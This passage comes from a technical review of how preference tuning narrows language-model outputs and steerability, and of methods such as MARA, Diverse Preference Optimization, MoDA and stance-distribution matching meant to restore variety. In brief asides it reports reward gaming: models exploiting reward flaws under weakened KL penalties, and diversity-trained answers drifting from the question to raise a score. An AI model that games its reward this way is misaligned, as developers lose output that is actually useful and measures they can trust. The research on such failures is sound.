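A replication with political questions from Pew surveys weakens the link between recognition and steering. The researchers trained Llama towards the majority position of either very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans. Steerability fell from 46% to 31% while recognition rose from 13% to 33%, so a loss of recognition can't explain the drop in steerability. Recognition training still helped, as it had in the original experiment, raising steerability to 66% and recognition to 64%.

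The main limitation of these experiments is their deliberately one-sided training. Every run without reversed labels rewarded the same pole on every question, whereas developers of deployed models combine many goals and kinds of data. The experiments show that standard methods can make a model hard to steer, but not how often this happens in practice. Sorensen and colleagues provide better evidence about released models, and they found much smaller and less consistent losses.

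### When a consistent answer is the aim

A central purpose of tuning is to make some answers rare. Dierking and colleagues acknowledge this and consider a narrow default useful when a model knows nothing about the user, as long as the user can override it. Santurkar and colleagues warn against treating a match with public opinion as a goal in itself, because a model that reproduced every view in proportion to its popularity would also reproduce racist ones. They add that adapting too readily to each user's views could deepen polarisation.

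People who defend consistent defaults are usually thinking of questions where some common answers are false or harmful, as in Rafailov and colleagues' example of a widespread misconception. Critics of narrowing usually have in mind questions on which reasonable people differ, such as whether a president is doing a good job or whether to put family before career. They are also concerned with survey simulation, which aims to reproduce the spread of people's answers. A developer can train a model for this purpose on real respondents' answers, as Skobelev and colleagues did, without changing the defaults of a general chatbot.

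A model can respond consistently to contested questions without favouring one side. It could give every user the same summary of the main arguments, which would count as low output diversity but still cover all the views. Multiple-choice tests can't detect this because they make the model pick an option. Santurkar and colleagues note that developers encourage feedback-tuned models to avoid taking sides on contentious issues, yet in their test such models declined to answer as little as 1% to 2% of the time. The same models might be more balanced in conversation.

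The two sides disagree more about steering. Someone who wants help writing a speech against their own position needs a model that can argue for views it doesn't favour by default. Few people would want a model to be as flexible about writing racist propaganda, so a developer may reasonably make some views hard to elicit. The DPO results suggest that a model can have a firm default and still argue for other views when asked, at least when β is large enough.

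## Can a model be tuned on preferences without losing variety?

The simplest way to keep variety is to tune less, for example with a larger β, but Dierking and colleagues point out that this also gives up some of the improvements that developers tune for. Some developers of reasoning models have instead weakened or replaced the KL penalty. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on RLVR, reports that these changes can raise pass@k but often make training unstable, so that the model exploits flaws in the reward or does worse on its first attempt. Other methods change the objective more deeply, reward different answers, or change only how people sample from the model.

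### Rewarding spread

Xiao and colleagues propose preference matching, which replaces the KL penalty with an entropy term:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)-\log\pi(y)\big]$$

The average of $-\log\pi(y)$ is the entropy of the model's outputs, which grows as they spread over more responses. The algebra that gave the RLHF optimum now gives

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{r(y')}}$$

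If people prefer A to B by 60:40, the score gap is log 1.5, and the optimal model produces A exactly 1.5 times as often as B, regardless of the reference model's probabilities. Xiao and colleagues prove that no other penalty based only on a response's probability achieves this match, except versions with added terms that don't change the optimum.

In this form, the method fails on real text. The objective no longer includes the reference model, so only the reward model can keep the tuned model from producing nonsense. OPT-1.3B has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, so there are about 2.5 billion possible two-token strings. A good response that scores ten points more than each meaningless string is only 22,000 times as likely as any one of them, so the meaningless strings together are far more likely than the good response. When the researchers trained OPT-1.3B this way, its perplexity was about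 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF.

They therefore use the entropy term only where the reference model's probability is above a threshold, and keep the KL penalty elsewhere. To measure the result, they generated two responses to each test prompt and compared the tuned model's relative probabilities for the two with the vote the reward model predicts. The table shows their results for Llama-2-7B with β = 1 and a threshold of 0.3.

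| Measure | Standard RLHF | Preference matching with threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence from the reward model's preferences | 2.23 | 1.57 |
| Average length in tokens | 108 | 254 |
| Perplexity | 4.82 | 5.64 |
| Entropy | 1.05 | 0.79 |

The tuned model matched the predicted votes better, but its responses were more than twice as long and less varied by the paper's measure of diversity. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold concentrates the model's probability on responses that were already likely under the reference model.

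The objective may explain the extra length, since every token adds to $-\log\pi(y)$ and a longer response therefore gets a larger entropy bonus. With a lower threshold the average length was 256, which suggests that responses were reaching a length limit. Two responses of equal length usually have more similar probabilities than a short one and a long one, so some of the improvement from 2.23 to 1.57 may come from length alone.

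A threshold of 0.3 also makes little sense for a whole response, because a 100-token text almost never has a probability that high. The code presumably applies the threshold to individual tokens, which the paper's theorem would not cover because it concerns whole responses.

### Separating spread from closeness

The KL penalty combines two terms. One rewards entropy, and the other penalises responses that the reference model finds surprising. Soft Preference Learning, the method in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, gives each its own weight. If γ is the weight on entropy, the objective and its optimum are

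$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}[r]+\gamma H(\pi)-\beta H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),\qquad \pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\Big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}\Big)^{\beta/\gamma}$$

Here $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the model's responses, and $H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is their average surprise under the reference model. Setting γ equal to β gives standard RLHF, and setting β to 0 and γ to 1 gives preference matching. A larger γ flattens RLHF's optimal distribution over whole responses.

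In the paper's example, a population splits 80 to 20. Standard RLHF gives the majority's answer more than 99.999% of the time, while the paper's method can restore the 80:20 split. With equal reference probabilities, those figures correspond to a β of about 0.1 and a γ of 1.

Flattening also weakens the reference model's influence. At those settings, the optimum raises reference probabilities to the power 0.1. A garbled response that the reference model considers a billion times less likely than a sensible one becomes only about eight times less likely, before the reward is taken into account. With γ at twice β, the ratio is about 32,000, which protects much better against nonsense. But at β = 0.1, that setting turns the 80:20 vote into 99.9% for the majority. A developer therefore has to choose between reproducing votes and relying on the reference model to exclude bad text.

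The new method's clearest practical gain is on hard maths problems. Between 30% and 40% of a DPO model's solutions were duplicates. The new method produced more varied reasoning, which raised the chance of finding a good solution among many samples. It also gave more diversity than DPO at the same quality when DPO was sampled at various temperatures.

### Raising the reward of rare answers

Entropy bonuses apply to every response, good or bad. GX-Chen and colleagues instead adjust the rewards of good responses only, using a method called MARA (mode anchored reward augmentation). They derive it from the ratio of two responses' probabilities at the RLHF optimum. When the rewards are equal, this ratio is the same as in the reference model. To make the two responses equally likely, the rarer one needs a reward that is higher by exactly enough to offset its lower probability under the reference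 model.

The method uses a good answer $z$ that the reference model already finds likely as an anchor. Any other good answer $y$ then gets the reward

$$r'(y)=r(z)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

Suppose a question has a common good answer, a rare good answer and a bad one, and β is 0.1. The rare answer's bonus is 0.1 × log 50, or 0.39.

| Answer | Reference | Reward | Standard optimum | MARA reward | MARA optimum |
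|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common and good | 50% | 1 | 98% | 1 | 50% |
| Rare and good | 1% | 1 | 2% | 1.39 | 50% |
| Bad | 49% | 0 | 0.004% | 0 | 0.002% |

The bad answer stays rare because its reward doesn't change. The bonus needed to make the two good answers equally likely shrinks with β, and at β = 0.001 it is 0.004. GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on language tasks with and without checkable answers and on a model that designs molecules. They report more diversity with no loss of quality.

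The main risk is that the reward model rates a bad answer as good. The less likely that answer is, the larger the bonus it gets, so errors in unusual text do the most damage. The method also equalises probability across differently worded good responses, not across ideas. If two of three good responses express the same idea, that idea gets two thirds of the probability.

Sinha and colleagues pursue a similar goal by dividing each reward by how often its outcome appears. This is the change that recovered missing answers on HypoSpace. At their optimum, an outcome's probability is proportional to its reward, so the four responses in the earlier example, with rewards of 1.0, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9, would have probabilities of 26%, 26%, 24% and 24%. They argue that the KL penalty is then needed only to keep the model near its starting point, not to prevent collapse. But proportional probabilities suit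 tasks with a clear line between right and wrong. If a task has one excellent answer with a reward of 1 and a hundred mediocre ones with rewards of 0.5, the model would produce the excellent one only 2% of the time.

### Choosing different winners

Developers can also keep the DPO loss and change how they choose the preference pairs. They commonly sample several responses, score them with a reward model and train on the best against the worst. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead form a group of the highest-scoring responses and a group of the lowest-scoring ones. They use the most unusual response in the top group as the winner and the least unusual response in the bottom group as the loser.

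For example, four stories might score 9.0, 8.5, 2.0 and 1.0. The usual method pairs the 9.0 story, as the winner, with the 1.0 story. If the top group includes every story above 7, and the 8.5 story has a plot the model rarely produces, the 8.5 story becomes the winner. This works against any tendency of raters to favour typical text, because an unusual response can win with a slightly lower score.

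The researchers define "unusual" in three ways: low probability under the model, use of rare words, or the judgment of another language model. In their first test, a model had to invent a person, giving a first name, city of birth and occupation in a set format. They drew 10,000 outputs from each model and counted distinct names, cities and jobs as a share of the valid outputs. In the table, "online" training means sampling new responses from the current model at every step.

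| Model | Distinct attributes | Valid format | Reward model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, before training | 24.1% | 45.5% | 0.141 |
| DPO | 20.4% | 99.3% | 0.142 |
| Diverse Preference Optimization | 45.7% | 97.3% | 0.139 |
| Online DPO | 8.5% | 99.99% | 0.139 |
| Online Diverse Preference Optimization | 54.1% | 99.8% | 0.141 |

The share for GPT-4o was only 1.2%. Online DPO lost more variety than ordinary DPO, as the researchers expected, because the model trains on its own outputs, which become less varied as training continues. Choosing unusual outputs as the preferred responses reversed that effect. The true gain over the untrained model is probably larger than the table shows, because fewer than half of the untrained model's outputs were valid and a smaller sample contains fewer repeats.

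Lanchantin and colleagues report that story diversity rose 74.6%, with a similar win rate in quality comparisons. On general instructions, diversity was 46.2% higher than with DPO, and the win rate was 2.4% higher.

One drawback is that the losing output is no longer necessarily bad. In the persona task, every valid output had the same reward, so winners and losers were both valid, and training made common names less likely just because they were common. The word-frequency version produced roughly 4,900 distinct first names in 9,873 valid outputs. A real population repeats its popular names, but this measure counts each repeat as a failure.

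### Rewarding quality and diversity together

In reinforcement learning, developers can add a diversity score to the reward, but combining it with quality is difficult. DARLING, a method from 2025, multiplies the two scores. Suppose a garbled response scores 0.1 for quality and 1.0 for diversity, while a sensible one scores 0.8 and 0.2. Multiplying the scores favours the sensible response by 0.16 to 0.10, whereas adding them would favour the garbled one by 1.1 to 1.0.

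*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) compares DARLING with Diverse Preference Optimization and the paper's own method, MoDA. MoDA trains a model to answer the same prompt in six numbered roles, using plain instructions such as "You are role 3". An answer earns a diversity reward equal to its distance from the nearest answer by another role, but only if a reward model scores it above a threshold based on the original model's answers. The model gives a single ordinary answer when the prompt doesn't include a role.

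| Qwen3-8B without reasoning | Embedding diversity | Average on seven ability tests | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.164 | 62.9% | 84.5% |
| DARLING, trained on the paper's prompts | 0.312 | 57.9% | 63.5% |
| DARLING, trained on its usual prompts | 0.229 | 62.7% | 77.9% |
| Diverse Preference Optimization | 0.271 | 66.2% | 80.5% |
| MoDA | 0.419 | 73.2% | 86.7% |

The diversity figures average four sets of creative and scientific prompts. DARLING nearly doubled diversity with the paper's prompts, but accuracy on school maths fell by 21 percentage points. Some of its variety came from worse answers. On the task of proposing a new research paper, its diversity rose from 0.155 to 0.541, while the quality score fell from 4.25 to 2.33. The difference between the two DARLING rows shows how much the results depend on the choice of prompts. The comparison comes from the developers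 of a competing method.

Further tests in *Forty Shades of Blue* show why the quality threshold is needed. Training on diversity alone produced the most varied answers, but accuracy collapsed when the model answered in its roles. Adding the quality and diversity scores together worked only for some weights, because a low weight on diversity had little effect and a high one damaged the answers. Even with the threshold, the researchers had to penalise long responses and switches into other languages, which raise a diversity score without adding ideas.

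### Setting how often each view appears

The methods so far ask for more variety without specifying the mix of views. In stance-distribution matching, which Dierking and colleagues propose, a developer writes down how often each view should appear. The objective keeps the reward and the KL penalty and adds a second penalty, with weight λ, for departing from that target. If $p_{\mathrm{RLHF}}(s)$ is how often view $s$ appears at the ordinary optimum and $q(s)$ is the target, the new optimum has

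$$p^*(s)\;\propto\;p_{\mathrm{RLHF}}(s)^{1-a}\,q(s)^{a},\qquad a=\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\beta}$$

Suppose ordinary RLHF would express one of two views 98% of the time and the target is an even split. With λ equal to β, the odds fall from 49 to 1 to 7 to 1, so the dominant view appears 87.5% of the time. With λ a hundred times larger than β, the split is 51 to 49. At the optimum, responses within each view keep the same relative probabilities as under RLHF, so the method need not give up the best way of expressing a view.

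Estimating the mix of views for each prompt would take too many samples. Dierking and colleagues instead use one AI judge to pick out the prompts where the disagreement is relevant and another to place each response on a scale from 1 to 7. They pool recent ratings across these prompts and reward responses at under-represented points on the scale. Pooling means the model could take one side on half the questions and the opposite side on the rest. They consider this acceptable because users rarely ask the same question repeatedly and the overall mix is what matters.

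Two small experiments used a Llama 3 model and the cultural-values questions from the same researchers' earlier tests. Each run rewarded one side of one value and set a target for another.

| Target set for | Divergence from target | Rewarded side of the other value |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to authority | 0.58 → 0.24 | 43% → 97% |
| Individual or group | 1.12 → 0.67 | 82% → 91% |

In both runs, the model moved towards the target on one value and became more one-sided on the other, as the reward intended, so training can pursue both aims at once. The second run improved less, partly because many questions about individualism also involve enjoyment, which the reward pushed in one direction. Each setup was run only once, and the same AI judge supplied the training signal and measured the results.

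Most of the second run's improvement came from a drop in neutral answers, which the target had given no weight, from 24% to 14%. A developer who thinks a balanced summary is the best reply to a contested question would have set the opposite target, and the same method would have made the model less willing to take sides.

### Who should choose the mix?

Dierking and colleagues separate the technical problem of making a model follow a principle from the problem of choosing the principle, and they leave the choice of target open. No available source of targets is neutral. Survey results depend on who is surveyed, pooled votes depend on who votes, and the proportions in a base model's output depend on which text its developers kept.

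Equal shares are less fair than they look, because someone has to decide which views to list. If the list has two opposing positions, each gets 50%. Adding a middle position reduces each share to a third. If one side's supporters then persuade the developer to count their position as two, the list has four entries and that side gets half. MARA treats good answers equally, so whoever sets the threshold for "good" makes the same choice.

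The ordinary RLHF optimum also implies a mix of outputs, so declining to set a target doesn't avoid having to choose one. An explicit target at least lets outsiders see the choice and object to it. For survey simulation, the obvious target is the surveyed population's answers, but a general chatbot has no obvious target.

Training a model to give a mix of answers also requires deciding which prompts should get one. In stance-distribution matching, an AI judge decides this for each prompt. If the judge misclassified a factual question as a question of values, training would teach the model to give false answers in the prescribed proportion.

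### Turning up the temperature

Users can often change a model's temperature after its training is finished. At temperature $T$, the sampling program raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together but never changes their order, so an idea that tuning has made rare stays rarer than the most common one.

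Suppose tuning has left an alternative idea with a probability of 0.1% at the word where the two ideas diverge, and the favoured idea has the other 99.9%. At a temperature of 1.4, the alternative rises to only 0.7%. At an ordinary word elsewhere in the text, one token might have 99.9% while 50,000 unsuitable tokens share the remaining 0.1%. At the same temperature, those unsuitable tokens together rise to about 14%, so the text breaks down long before the alternative idea becomes common.

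In an example from the slides for *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, a DPO model sampled at a temperature of 1.4 began a two-sentence story about a doctor normally, but the text then turned into stray characters and fragments of code. A model trained with Soft Preference Learning, with γ set to twice β, wrote a coherent story from the same prompt. The results differ because Soft Preference Learning flattens the distribution over whole responses, whereas temperature flattens the distribution for each token separately, regardless of whether coherent text can follow an unlikely token.

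Programs can discard the least likely tokens before sampling, which prevents most nonsensical output. But a cut-off that removes tokens with a probability of 0.1% or less also removes any alternative idea that depends on one of those tokens.

### Asking for several answers

Verbalized sampling changes the prompt instead of the training. Zhang, Yu and colleagues ask the model for several answers in one response, with a probability for each. A tuned model that always gives the same joke when asked for one has to produce different jokes when asked for five. In creative writing, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as a direct request. In a comparison across training stages, the method recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity.

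This result conflicts with a strong reading of the Olmo 3 study, in which Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made at the time of use cannot by themselves restore variety. They changed the temperature and suppressed the model's reasoning, but still compared answers written separately. A request for a list is a different test, because the model's earlier answers are in its context and it can avoid repeating them. Jang and colleagues found the same contrast in GPT-4o, which could write out a distribution that it could not reproduce in separate calls. Some of the variety that seems lost is therefore still in the model's weights.

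The evidence still supports a weaker version of the Olmo 3 conclusion. A third of the base model's diversity was still missing, although some of that missing diversity may have been errors. Prompting also increased diversity less than training did in *Forty Shades of Blue*, where MoDA's embedding diversity was 77% higher than the original model's when both were given the same numbered roles. Another prompting method in that paper, which has the model generate a random string and use it to choose an answer, raised average diversity only from 0.174 to 0.230, and its quality score on one creative benchmark fell from 4.90 to 0.46. A direct test would apply verbalized sampling to all 13 versions of Olmo 3 and measure variety among the good answers only.

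Asking for a list also has drawbacks. Five long stories take about five times as much text as one. The stated probabilities are the model's estimates, which vary widely between models, as Huang and colleagues found for airports. If every user receives a similar list and picks the first item, users will still end up with similar outputs, even if each list is varied. A program could avoid this by choosing from the list at random.

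### What diversity scores miss

A model trained to increase a diversity score can do so in ways its developers did not intend. With reasoning switched on, MoDA's embedding diversity on the Infinity-Chat prompts rose from 0.136 to 0.909, so two answers to the same prompt had an average similarity of only about 0.09. Jiang and colleagues found similarities of 0.1 to 0.2 between answers to unrelated prompts. The two papers may have used different embedding models, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a similarity that low suggests that some answers had drifted from the question. *Forty Shades of Blue* doesn't show whether this happened, because its quality figure for these prompts comes from the ability tests and not from the answers themselves. On another creative benchmark, quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39 in the same setting.

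The size of the gain also depends on the measure. Without reasoning, embedding distance on these prompts rose by 265%, while a measure based on whether one answer implies another rose by 18%. The larger gain was on the measure closest to MoDA's training reward, which was itself an embedding distance.

One of the paper's examples shows a pattern that such scores can overlook. Asked for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books, the original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. MoDA's six roles named six different books, but four of the titles contained "night" (*The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*). A count of distinct titles gives this set the highest possible score, even though the titles are repetitive and several of the books fit the request less well than *To Kill a Mockingbird*.

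Fiction leaves even more room for hidden repetition. A 2026 study found that stories from models trained to preserve diversity still shared emotional arcs and types of opening. Two stories with different heroes, settings and vocabulary can score as very different even if both open with someone waking up and move from grief to acceptance. Developers could reward variety in arcs, but they would need another model to label the arcs, and the model writing the stories could learn to exploit the labeling model's mistakes.
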